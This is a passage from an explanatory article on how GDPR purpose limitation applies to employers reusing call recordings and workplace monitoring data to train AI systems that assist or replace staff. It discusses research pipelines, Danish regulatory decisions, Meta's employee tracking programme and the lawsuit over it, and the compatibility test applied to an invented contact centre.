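# Purpose limitation and the reuse of employee call recordings and monitoring data to train AI that replaces workers

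## What employers record and how it becomes training data

Under the data protection rule of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects information about people must state why it is collecting it and may not later use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. In the European Union, the rule is in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept a very similar law after leaving the EU.

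Employers record calls, chats and computer activity, mostly to check quality. These interaction records (recordings, transcripts, chat logs, keystrokes and screen captures) are also very good material for building software that does the same work. An employer that began recording ten years ago to coach its staff may now hold much of the data it needs to replace some of them. Whether it may use the records that way depends partly on the law and partly on what the files contain and what engineers do with them.

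### Who records, and why

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 UK call-centre workers in November 2025 for *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026). Among respondents in telecoms and finance, 81.3% worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis (software that rates the emotional tone of a conversation). The figure covers only those two sectors, so it is a poor guide to others, such as hotels.

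Employers have long recorded calls, but supervisors used to review only a sample. Software can now review every call, which employers present as fairer to workers and better at spotting training needs. MaxContact's *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Conduct Risk Report* (2026), a vendor's survey of 285 centres under the UK's financial regulator, found that AI reviews every call at almost half of them. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related scores can change the variable part of workers' pay by up to 40%.

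Co-op Legal Services, a British company that advises callers on probate, wills and estates, uses an OpenAI system that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores (Rose, 2026, *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*). The company says it does this to keep service consistent, improve coaching and meet its duties to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's original story, adds that the monitoring covers dozens of staff and that the company also uses the data to find ways to raise sales. Neither account mentions any plan to train an AI system to do the recorded employees' work. But scoring every call usually requires a machine-readable version of it, which is the first thing an engineer building such a replacement would ask for.

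The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), a public body that handles complaints about government departments and the health service in England, will not switch off recording when a complainant asks. Its *casework call recording policy* gives the reasons as quality monitoring, protecting staff from verbal abuse, and keeping its data sets whole. In giving the last reason, PHSO already treats the recordings as a collection worth having for its own sake.

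Outside contact centres, employers record keyboard and screen activity. About a third of UK employers monitor emails, browsing or screens, according to The Guardian's *A third of UK firms using 'bossware' to monitor workers' activity*, and roughly one in seven record or review screen activity. Most of this monitoring is for security and productivity, but Meta tracked keystrokes and screens specifically to train AI until it paused the programme in June 2026.

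### From a call to a working system

Several research teams have published enough detail to trace a call from recording to training data. Echeverria, Oliveira and Federson (2026), in *Call2Instruct*, started with more than 3,000 recordings of customer calls in the telecommunications sector, which already had the customer and the call handler (the human employee who takes the call) on separate audio channels. They removed background noise and the automated menu at the start. At this stage the recordings still contain everything the two people said, including any names, and their voices.

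Speech recognition software then turns the audio into text. Echeverria and colleagues found that it misspelled names and sometimes produced repetitive nonsense during silences. The transcript does not contain the speakers' voices, but the employer still has them for as long as it keeps the audio.

When both people are recorded on one track, software has to work out who said what, which is called diarisation. *Dialogue to Detection* (2026), which describes a system for spotting insurance fraud, assumes that the call handler speaks first. If that fails, the system relies on the fact that a centre has a limited number of call handlers, who use scripted openings and recognisable phrases. Text with no name in it can therefore still point to a small group of employees, perhaps even to one. The system also turns the caller's speech into an embedding, a string of numbers that captures how a voice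 sounds, to compare it with other voices. A numerical record of a voice can therefore remain after the call has been transcribed. The engineers did this only to callers, but the technique works on anyone's speech.

Software then masks the transcript by replacing names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders. It misses some, because names garbled in transcription are hard to detect. The masked transcript still shows how a call handler works, including the order in which they ask questions and the phrase that calms an angry customer. In the Call2Instruct design, each entry in the database of questions and answers also kept the identifier of the original audio file, so anyone with access to both the database and the recordings could trace a masked sentence back to the voice of the person who said it.

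Engineers then label the calls by what the caller wanted and how the conversation went. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for Dialpad, a business telephone company, in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*. They took about 350,000 transcripts from large organisations in ten industries and grouped them by the call-purpose label already in each organisation's logs. A language model listed the steps that the human call handler took in each call, and clustering similar sequences gave 858 workflows. Automated checks cut these to 130, and human experts cut them to 80. Each of the 80 became a "skill description", a set of instructions for an AI agent (software that carries out tasks or conversations by itself). Laskar and colleagues mask personal identifiers before they share data with closed models, which other companies run.

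Quality is another label, and it determines whose calls become training data. In *From Transcripts to AI Agents*, Pachtrachai, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether each of the call handler's utterances fitted what the caller had said so far, and whether it was polite, clear and complete. A transcript's score on each of these two criteria was the share of those utterances that met it. The researchers combined the two scores and kept only transcripts above 0.8. From those, they repeatedly picked the transcript that added the most topics not yet covered. An employer that already scores its calls for coaching has a rough version of this filter.

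Engineers use the selected calls in different ways, all loosely called "training". In the strict sense, the word means fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the numerical weights inside a model. For each customer question, Echeverria and colleagues searched the whole collection for the three closest answers, regardless of who gave them, and had ChatGPT rewrite and merge them into one. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. The model stayed on topic but was sometimes too generic to solve a particular problem, and they ran no quantitative test. Merging the answers removes most of an individual's phrasing but keeps the call handlers' collective knowledge, which is what the engineers wanted.

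Other systems do not change the model's weights. Pachtrachai and colleagues put the extracted knowledge in a store that the model searches during a call. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025), an earlier Dialpad paper, likewise extracts question-and-answer pairs from old transcripts and rewrites them to make sense without the rest of the call. Laskar and colleagues used their workflows to build a test of 500 invented customer scenarios. The best of the 17 models in their main test was GPT-5.4, no longer OpenAI's newest, which passed 45% of the scenarios on average.

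An AI system best preserves an individual's way of working when its engineers set out to keep it. For *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1,000 sales calls and sorted them into top and average performers. They used about 40 of the best calls to draft a job description with a conversational style. From about 40 calls per topic, they took product facts, common objections, persuasive techniques and ways to close a sale. They put all of this into a written "playbook" that the model receives at the start of every conversation, and added light fine-tuning on 50 question-and-answer pairs and a dozen well-handled objections. Forty calls could easily come from a handful of people.

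Seven evaluators then scored the AI agent on 22 criteria without knowing which recordings had a human seller. The agent matched the human sellers in introducing itself and explaining the product but was worse at handling objections and pushing for the sale. After revisions, its scores on both rose by roughly 20%. The agent speaks with a synthetic voice, so customers do not hear the recorded sellers' voices. This was a design choice. Kaewtawee and colleagues note that other software can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio.

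The last stage is deployment. In tests with simulated callers, the system built by Pachtrachai and colleagues handled about 30% of calls without a human in estate agency and specialist recruitment, two fields they chose for their difficulty. Commercial products do better in easier settings. The trade publication CXM reports that Presence, OpenAI's customer service product, resolves 75% of inbound calls on OpenAI's own support line. Presence also reviews live sessions and proposes fixes for staff to approve, so the collection of calls continues after deployment. The same article cites a finding from the communications company Sinch that 74% of organisations that had deployed a customer-facing AI agent later rolled it back or shut it down, most often because it exposed personal data.

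Screen recordings can go through a shorter version of the same process. In *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents on old office software, a Google model wrote the steps for each task from a single recording of the task done correctly. The model had only the video, with mouse clicks highlighted, and no keystroke log, so it could miss shortcuts and unspoken assumptions. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes an AI agent that failed to compile bills into a spreadsheet until the researchers gave it the steps a human had followed. It then went through the bills one by one, as the human had, and completed the task correctly. On another task, the human's steps made no difference, probably because the agent already knew the procedure but could not carry it out.

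### Assistance tools and replacement systems

The same transcripts can also go into an assistance tool, which suggests replies or next steps to a human call handler. The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), followed 5,172 customer support workers at a software firm as it introduced such a tool. The workers could edit or ignore every suggestion. With the tool, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced gained about 30%. After two months in the job, workers with the tool did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months. Weaker workers also began to write more like the stronger ones, which suggests that the tool was passing on the best workers' habits.

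*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba with a tool that the company had trained on service chats, order details and customer information. This tool also left the decision to the human. Speed and customer ratings improved on average, but the top performers' ratings fell. The workers whose skill is most useful for training such a tool may therefore benefit least from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a milder effect, a small drop in quality among the most skilled workers.

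The two kinds of system differ in who conducts the conversation and answers for it. This difference is hard to see from the data, and the developers' descriptions help little. Kaewtawee and colleagues regard their AI agent as a way to augment human staff, although it makes sales calls from greeting to close. They say its playbook would also serve as a training manual for those staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose tool left humans in charge, note that firms may later try to build more powerful systems that replace labour altogether.

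### The vocabulary of data protection

American law generally lets an organisation use data unless a statute forbids it, whereas European law requires a justification for every use. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) sets out the main terms.

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Indirect identification is enough, so a transcript filed under a staff number instead of a name is still personal data. Such data is pseudonymised, which means that someone has replaced the identifiers but could restore them. The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, which can no longer be linked to a person. Processing means practically anything done with personal data, including storing and erasing it. It therefore includes fine-tuning a model on transcripts and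 extracting material from them for a playbook or an examination.

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. An employer that records its own staff is a controller, and the cloud company that stores the files is normally a processor. If the cloud company starts using the files for its own product, it becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties, because it is deciding the purpose.

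Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, one of six grounds in Article 6(1) of the GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. The last lets an organisation use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned override its own. Purpose limitation is a separate requirement, though people often confuse the two. A call centre may have a valid legal basis for recording calls to settle disputes, but that alone does not entitle it to use the recordings for something else. Using data for a new purpose is called further processing, and Article 6(4) lists the factors that decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Weighing these factors is known as the compatibility test.

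Every call contains the personal data of at least two people. The caller's data includes a name, an account and a reason for calling, and sometimes details of a bereavement or a debt. The call handler's includes their voice, pace, manner of dealing with people and, increasingly, a score. Masking software mostly protects the caller because it looks for names and account numbers, and little of what a transcript reveals about a call handler takes that form. The call handler's half of the conversation is the valuable one for anyone building a replacement system. A call handler may appear in an archive thousands of times, and a caller only once or twice.

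### An invented contact centre

An invented example makes the legal questions easier to follow. A contact centre in the EU employs 300 call handlers. A recorded message tells callers that the centre records calls "for quality and training purposes". It holds two million transcripts, or about 6,700 for each present post, though in a trade where people come and go many of them would be the work of former employees. The management is considering four uses:

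- **Use A:** coaching the call handlers, with the transcripts showing what each of them does well or badly.
- **Use B:** an assistance tool that suggests replies while a call handler runs the call.
- **Use C:** a voice AI agent that takes over most of the calls.
- **Use D:** giving the transcripts to a software vendor, which will use them to improve the general product it sells to everyone.

With A, the lessons the centre draws from a transcript go back to the person who took the call. With B, they spread to colleagues, and some of the best call handlers may see no benefit. C puts most of the 300 jobs in doubt. With D, the transcripts go to an outside company with its own purposes and probably other customers in the same business, so the call handlers' knowledge could end up helping a competitor. Much of the engineering for B would carry over to C, and the centre could switch between them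 without recording another call.

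## What a notice of recording for quality and training permits

The recorded message at the invented contact centre explains only that calls are recorded "for quality and training purposes". What those words cover matters because any later use of the recordings has to be compatible with them.

### What counts as a purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires the purpose to be specified, explicit and legitimate. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection regulators until 2018, explained these words in its 2013 opinion on purpose limitation. The opinion was not binding. It interpreted the 1995 directive, which the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR hardly changed the wording on this point.

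A purpose is specified if the organisation has settled it by the time it collects the data, in enough detail for an outsider to tell which uses fall within it. The Working Party considers descriptions such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" usually too vague unless the organisation adds more detail. If a purpose has no clear limits, a regulator cannot check whether the company has kept to it, and the company cannot work out which data it needs or which safeguards to apply. "Improving service" is also too vague, because an employer could say it covers replacing a curt call handler with software that answers at once, as well as coaching them.

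An explicit purpose must be clear enough for the company's staff, the regulator and the people in the recordings to understand it in the same way. A legitimate purpose must comply with the law as a whole, including employment and consumer law, as well as having a legal basis under Article 6. No general rule of EU law forbids an employer to automate a job, so replacing call handlers would probably count as a legitimate purpose, provided the employer respects the rights of any works council (an elected body of employees that the employer must inform and consult).

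The Working Party warned that a detailed notice in legal language can be counterproductive, and accepted that one overall purpose can cover several related operations. Recording a call, transcribing it and playing part of it back to the call handler can all be part of coaching. But an organisation should not use one broad purpose to justify uses that are only remotely connected to it. A vague notice does not give the organisation more freedom either. If a notice is unclear or misleading, the Working Party would reconstruct the real purpose from the facts, including what the people concerned could reasonably have expected.

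### Two meanings of "training"

Most callers who hear that a call may be recorded for "quality and training" probably imagine a supervisor playing it to a new employee. An engineer may take "training" to mean training a model, so an employer might argue that it has been telling callers about AI training all along.

The argument that "training" includes training AI models is weak for old recordings, because the purpose is set at the time of the call. A manager who approved the message in 2016 almost certainly meant coaching. With a more recent message, the employer may have meant AI models, but callers and call handlers understood it differently, so the purpose was not explicit.

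A post published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that companies may record calls for "training and service improvement" without asking for consent. It still uses "training" in the ordinary sense, and all its examples are of employees learning to recognise fraudulent callers or to stop talking too fast.

"Quality" is a vaguer word than "training". In a call centre it normally means checking calls against a standard, as Co-op Legal Services does with its pass and fail scores. An employer could read it more broadly to include the quality of an AI agent's answers, though few callers would think of that.

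The recorded message also informs only the caller. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller to inform everyone from whom it collects data, so the employer must tell its call handlers separately, usually in a staff privacy notice. If that notice mentions only coaching and complaints, a broader message to callers does not widen the purpose for which the employer holds the call handlers' data.

The message describes coaching (use A in the invented example). Whether it also covers the assistance tool (use B) is arguable. The tool passes on good habits, as coaching does, but mostly to people other than the employee who took the call. The voice AI agent (use C) does not teach employees anything, and a caller would be unlikely to guess from the message that a software vendor might receive the recording for its own product (use D). Uses C and D may still be lawful, because the GDPR allows further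 processing that passes the compatibility test in Article 6(4), but the word "training" in the message does not exempt the centre from that test.

The call centre could change its message to say, "We record calls to coach our staff and to build software that will answer calls in their place." That wording would be specific and clear, but the centre would still need a legal basis. The new message would apply only to new calls, so the two million existing transcripts would keep their old purpose.

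A centre with a new message and a valid legal basis could soon record enough new calls to do without the archive. If the archive built up evenly over two years, at a million calls a year (roughly 15 per call handler per working day), the centre would take about 4,000 calls every working day. Kaewtawee and colleagues started from a sample of about 1,000 when they built their telesales agent. Matching the 350,000 transcripts that Laskar and colleagues grouped for Dialpad would take a little over four months.

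### How Denmark treats recorded calls

The Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has dealt with recording for "training" more directly than most regulators. Its best-known decision, from April 2019, concerned TDC, the country's largest telecommunications company. According to Ballard Spahr's *Denmark DPA Rules on How GDPR Applies to Voice Recordings* (2019), TDC told customers that it might record calls for training purposes but gave them no way to accept or refuse. When one customer asked TDC to stop recording, the company replied that this was not possible, and the customer complained.

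Datatilsynet ordered TDC to stop recording calls for training until it had a technical solution for obtaining the caller's consent, according to Fox Rothschild's *Danish DPA*, another law firm's summary. Bloomberg Law's *Telecom Voice Recording Ban Is Test Case for EU Privacy Rules* (2019) describes a broader ban on recording "for training or any other purpose" until TDC offered consent or an opt-out. The narrower version fits better with the regulator's own statements, which treat recording for other reasons separately.

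Those statements appear in *Bidrag til besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 39 (BEU Alm. del)*, a letter that the regulator, Datatilsynet, sent to the Danish employment ministry in November 2019. A parliamentary committee had asked whether an organisation such as Det Faglige Hus, a Danish union, could record telemarketing calls in which it asked people about their existing union, without telling them or seeking consent. Datatilsynet answered by quoting its earlier position on two different purposes.

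A company that records calls for educational purposes should, as a starting point, have the consent of the people whose information it records. Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, had taken the same position under the law that preceded the GDPR. It could not rule out that a company might rely on legitimate interests instead, but only in "very special circumstances". The Danish phrase for educational purposes, *uddannelsesmæssige formål*, avoids the ambiguity of the English word "training" because *uddannelse* means the education of people. Danish engineers use the word *træning* for training a model.

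Recording to document an agreement is easier to justify, and Datatilsynet accepted that legitimate interests may be enough, depending on the case. The company needs a real business reason to prove what the parties said, and it must consider whether something less intrusive, such as a written confirmation afterwards, would be enough. It also matters whether both parties are professionals and recording is customary between them. A company that records a sale as proof of the contract therefore cannot assume it may also use the recording to teach its staff, let alone to build software.

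Read literally, Datatilsynet's wording on consent, "the persons about whom information is recorded", would include the call handler. But the complaint against TDC came from a customer, and the remedy gave customers a way to consent. Employee consent is also problematic because few employees can freely refuse their employer.

The IAPP post objects that the GDPR does not rank the six legal bases, so a regulator has no ground for insisting on consent when legitimate interests would do. It is right about the ranking, but legitimate interests come with conditions, and the post leaves some of them out. It recommends this legal basis partly because people "cannot prevent data collection by not giving or withdrawing consent", although Article 21 of the GDPR gives them a right to object. It also counts cost reduction among a call centre's legitimate interests, then weighs these interests only against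 customers' expectations and the effect on customers. It mentions call handlers only as beneficiaries of the training. If the cost to be reduced is their wages, leaving them out of the balance is a serious gap.

Datatilsynet has since moved closer to the objectors' position. DataGuidance's *Denmark* (2024) reports that the regulator published guidance on recording telephone calls in November 2020 and adjusted it on 3 April 2024 in light of European developments. Under the adjusted guidance, a company may also record calls to train staff without prior consent, relying on a balance of interests, if callers can opt out. TDC's customer would still have had a good complaint, because the company did not stop recording when asked.

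The guidance distinguishes recording calls for education from recording them for documentation. Under the guidance, a company recording for education should record only the calls it will use for that purpose, and Datatilsynet suggests deleting the recordings after about three months.

The three-month limit would require the invented centre to delete seven-eighths of its two million transcripts, because it records a million calls a year and could keep only 250,000. The other limit would leave far fewer. If supervisors go through four calls a month with each of the 300 call handlers, the centre uses 1,200 calls a month and should hold about 3,600 at any time, which is less than 0.2% of what it has now.

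An employer whose software scores every call could reply that it uses them all. If a regulator accepted automated scoring as staff education, the limit on volume would restrict little, leaving only the three-month limit. Call handlers could argue more convincingly that they learn nothing from a score no supervisor ever discusses with them.

Even 3,600 recordings would be enough to build some systems that replace workers. Echeverria and colleagues began with a little over 3,000, and Kaewtawee and colleagues drafted their agent's job description and conversational style from about 40. Limits on quantity and storage protect people against large archives, but they do not stop an employer from building an AI agent from a small, well-chosen set. To prevent that, the purpose of the recording has to exclude it. The Danish guidance concerns staff education and does not address whether a company may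 train a model on calls recorded for that purpose.

### A purpose declared openly at Meta

In April 2026 Meta told employees about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a programme to collect data from their computers for training AI, so it did not need to reinterpret an old notice. Roytburg (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on the work computers of US employees. The internal announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), said that AI models were good at research and coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A memo quoted in Carolan's *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (2026) said employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

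This is far more specific than "quality and training". Employees knew roughly what Meta was collecting and that the data would go into its models, but they knew less about what those models would eventually do. Meta's spokesperson spoke of AI agents that "help people complete everyday tasks using computers", whereas Carolan writes that the company wanted agents that could replace its own staff and hoped to sell them to other employers. A record of someone working through a dropdown menu is equally useful for either aim. Under the Working Party's approach, a European regulator could reasonably ask Meta which aim it had.

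Meta also made a promise that resembles purpose limitation, although the programme covered only US staff, whom the GDPR does not generally protect. Its spokesperson said the data "is not used for any other purpose", and the company had specifically ruled out using it to manage performance. But employees who asked whether they could decline were told there was "no opt-out on your work-provided laptop".

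Carolan says EU privacy law does not permit this kind of monitoring. A European Commission spokesperson was more guarded, telling her that the GDPR limits when a company may train AI on personal data and that the AI Act bans inferring employees' emotions. Li Andersson, the Finnish politician who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told her that privacy was the wrong starting point, because Meta was less interested in how individuals behaved than in pooling their labour to train its systems. Purpose limitation does little to address that complaint. It can force an employer to disclose that it is collecting data to automate jobs, but once the employer has done so, the objection needs other grounds.

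Employees objected immediately. The announcement came around the same time as a new round of layoffs, and workers interviewed for Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* were on edge about both. More than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition to scrap MCI, Business Standard reports. They feared that MCI would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared it would help build their replacements.

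At the start of June, Meta strengthened the tracker's privacy protections, let employees pause it for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in the company's Superintelligence Labs unit, described the changes in a memo. Only a narrower group, which included some remote workers, could opt out fully, according to *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026). The pause button partly addressed worries about passwords and private documents, but it didn't help people who objected to training AI with their ordinary work, because they would have had to keep pausing the tracker all day.

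On 22 June Meta paused the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open data collected through MCI. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the exposed material. Meta had set the access permissions wrongly, and no outsider had broken in. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and that it would investigate during the pause.

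Poor security is a different failing from use for a new purpose, but it can make such use easier. A promise to use data only to train models means little if any manager can open the files. The presence of performance data also suggests that a tool of this kind collects more than its designers need. Software that takes screenshots to learn about menus will record whatever else is on the screen, including information about colleagues.

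By mid-September MCI was still suspended, though Meta had not cancelled it. The company indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. Business Standard reported that Meta had not said how it had used the data or whether any had gone into a model. Employees therefore did not know whether Meta had used the data for the purpose it had announced.

### The claim that activity data helped select people for layoffs

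In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had used the data for another purpose, choosing whom to lay off. They were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whom Meta had selected for layoffs, and all had taken, requested or received approval for protected leave. According to Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, the employees claim that Meta made its selections with the help of internal AI systems, keystroke and activity data, figures on how much AI each person used, and performance rankings partly produced by algorithms. Someone on medical or parental leave produces no keystrokes, so such measures would count the absence as poor performance.

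The plaintiffs sued under employment and disability law and did not bring a data protection claim. But if they are right, Meta used data it had collected for AI training to judge employees, which it had said it would not do. This is the reverse of the contact centre's problem, where recordings made to judge and coach employees might be used to train AI.

HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that the complaint names the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a monitoring programme that the plaintiffs say Meta deployed across the workforce and only later announced internally under that name. They allege that it captured keystrokes, screens, messages, email and browser history, and in some cases voice and video. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026), they say that an engineer announced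 it in an internal post that few people would notice, and that at least some teams saw no request for consent. They accept that Meta used the data to build AI tools, but allege that this was not its only use of the data.

News of MCI broke in the third week of April, and the layoffs began on 20 May. If Meta started collecting data when it announced MCI, it would have had at most a month of data on each person, which is not much for a ranking. If it started earlier, as the plaintiffs say, their claim is more plausible, and Meta would also have been collecting data before it told employees why. In Europe that would be a breach in itself, because employers must have a purpose, and tell employees what it is, by the time collection begins.

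Meta says that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. That does not quite answer the point about reuse, since a human manager can also look at a productivity score. The plaintiffs say Meta drew such a score from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, according to an analysis for Reuters by Wiessner (2026). But they have produced no evidence that anyone used it to select people. Judge William Orrick said that "they were not in the rooms where it happened" and that, without evidence to the contrary, he had to take Meta at its word.

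Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, so Meta would have had to be able to show a regulator that it had kept to its stated purpose. In the California case, the employees had to show that Meta had departed from that purpose, and Meta held nearly all the relevant information.

In July Orrick refused to block the layoffs. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he found "serious questions going to the merits" but held that money could later compensate for most of the harm. The exception was the possible loss of immigration status, and he ordered Meta to explain how it had selected the four plaintiffs who held visas it sponsored. He was more sceptical at a hearing on 24 August. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the record did not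 persuade him that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, and that he said they probably would not get a longer-lasting order either. He thought the claims better suited to arbitration, the private process that the employees had agreed to use for workplace disputes. They can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions there, but arbitration is confidential, so the rest of Meta's workforce might never hear about it if an auditor found that the company had used the activity data.

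## The test for reusing data for a new purpose

The invented contact centre has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) before it builds a voice AI agent from its existing transcripts (use C) or gives them to a software vendor (use D). Applying the test to the assistance tool (use B) would also be wise.

A controller does not need the test if the people concerned consent to the new use, or if a law provides for that use to protect an important public interest. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a dispute over whether such a law could cover producing a staff register from tax inspections as evidence in a Swedish civil case. A contact centre that wants to automate its calls is unlikely to find such a law.

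Otherwise the controller must weigh five factors: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. Other factors can count too.

The Working Party discussed these factors in Opinion 03/2013, before they entered the GDPR. It pointed out that the law forbids incompatible uses, which is a little less strict than requiring compatible ones, so a new purpose is not automatically unlawful. In one of its examples, a shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables can obviously use the customer's address for deliveries. If the shop wants to send offers for dairy products, or pass the customer's details to a local butcher, it has to weigh the factors for each use, and the answers may differ. If it secretly gives bigger discounts to customers with Windows PCs than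 to those with Apple computers, that use is very probably incompatible.

The Working Party also wanted controllers to compare the two purposes themselves, not just the wording of a notice. A test based on wording would reward companies with the broadest notices.

### The Digi case

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained the test in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a new database to run tests and correct errors. It then failed to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and alerted Digi, which fixed the fault, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints,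 about €248,000, because it had kept the copy for nearly 18 months without a purpose.

Digi argued that the copy had the same purpose as the original because it kept subscribers' data available until the errors were fixed. The regulator replied that testing was a separate purpose. The Court treated the copy as a database for testing and correcting errors. It used "further processing" to mean anything a controller does with data after collecting it, which is broader than most lawyers' usage. However, it held that compatibility has to be assessed only if the purposes differ.

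In the Court's view, the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new use, and ensure that the new use does not depart from what people could legitimately expect. Digi's tests met this standard fairly easily. Digi held subscribers' data to provide the service they paid for, and errors in a subscriber database can disrupt that service. Nothing in the case file suggested that the data was sensitive or that the tests had harmed anyone, though the Court left this for the Hungarian judges to check. The test database counted as a compatible use, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*.

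The storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e) separately governed how long Digi could keep the copy. The CJEU held that a company may not keep a test database for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi said it had overlooked the database, but the Court considered this irrelevant.

A contact centre that passes the compatibility test would still have to delete its training copy of the transcripts after training. If its engineers retrain the model every few months, the centre has a reason to keep the copy longer, but it must be able to show that they need it.

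The storage rule also affects the original archive. Recital 50, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the GDPR, allows a controller to consider compatibility only "after having met all the requirements for the lawfulness of the original processing". If the centre kept a transcript for longer than coaching required, reusing it could fail the test before anyone weighs the compatibility factors.

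### The five factors applied to coaching, assistance and the vendor

**Link.** The Working Party asked whether the original purpose already implied the new use, or whether the new use was a logical next step. The further apart the two purposes are, the harder it is to show that they are compatible. Coaching is the original purpose, so it needs no comparison. The assistance tool is close to coaching, since both help a call handler deal with the next call. The vendor's aim of improving a product for all its customers has little to do with how well this centre's staff answer the phone.

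**Context and relationship.** This factor depends on what a reasonable person in the caller's or call handler's position would have expected, and on how freely they could have refused. The Working Party wanted a stricter assessment the less choice people had. Call handlers cannot refuse to be recorded and keep their jobs, and callers who hang up may have no other way of reaching the company. Many call handlers already use software that shows them information on screen during a call, so suggested replies would not surprise them much. Neither they nor the callers would expect another company to take the conversations for its own product.

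A promise can narrow these expectations. If the staff privacy notice says the centre will use recordings only for coaching and complaints, call handlers can reasonably expect no other uses, and even the assistance tool becomes harder to justify.

**Nature of the data.** Article 6(4) mentions special categories of data, such as health and trade union membership, and data about criminal convictions. The Working Party added others that need particular care, including biometric and communications data. At the contact centre this factor mostly protects callers, some of whom will explain that they missed a payment because they were in hospital. Masking software can remove a caller's name but leave such details in place. That matters for the assistance tool, and more for the vendor, because a second company then holds the details. Most of what call handlers say at work is not sensitive in this legal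 sense, but some will be, such as a handler's remark to a caller about the handler's own illness.

**Consequences.** The controller has to consider both good and bad effects. Among the bad effects, the Working Party included exclusion, discrimination, and the distress of losing control over one's information. It also regarded uncertainty as a reason for caution, especially when the data goes to a different controller. Coaching can help a call handler or lead to a bad appraisal, both familiar results of supervision.

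The assistance tool would help weaker call handlers most, but it could also lead to job losses. With the 15% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, about 260 call handlers could do the work of 300. Management would decide whether to cut 40 jobs or answer the phone faster, and the result of the test may depend on that decision. The centre cannot really know the consequences of the vendor's use of the data, because it doesn't control what the vendor builds or who buys it.

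**Safeguards.** Good safeguards can make up for some weakness in other parts of the test. The Working Party's examples were masking, aggregation, a chance to opt out, and technical separation that prevents anyone from using the data for decisions about individuals. The controller must also state the new purpose clearly. For the assistance tool, the centre could mask the transcripts and stop managers from tracing a suggested reply back to the person who first used it. A contract could impose similar limits on the vendor, but the more it restricts the vendor's use of the data for its own product, the less of use D remains.

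Coaching does not require the test. But if the centre used the same notes to choose people for redundancy, that would be a new purpose with serious consequences.

The assistance tool probably passes the test if the centre masks the transcripts and does not plan to cut staff. The result could change if internal documents described the tool as the first stage of a voice AI agent, because a regulator would then have to assess the purpose of building that agent too.

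Giving the transcripts to the vendor probably fails the test. It might pass if the vendor acted purely as a processor and built something for this centre alone, but that would be use B or C carried out by a contractor. If the centre could truly anonymise the transcripts first, the GDPR would not apply to what the vendor received.

### The argument against training a replacement system

The case that use C is incompatible has four premises, which correspond to four of the five factors.

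1. **The link is weak.** Coaching assumes that the call handler will take the next call, whereas a replacement system takes it instead. Digi's tests supported the service for which subscribers had given their data. The AI agent would end the employment in which the centre recorded the calls.
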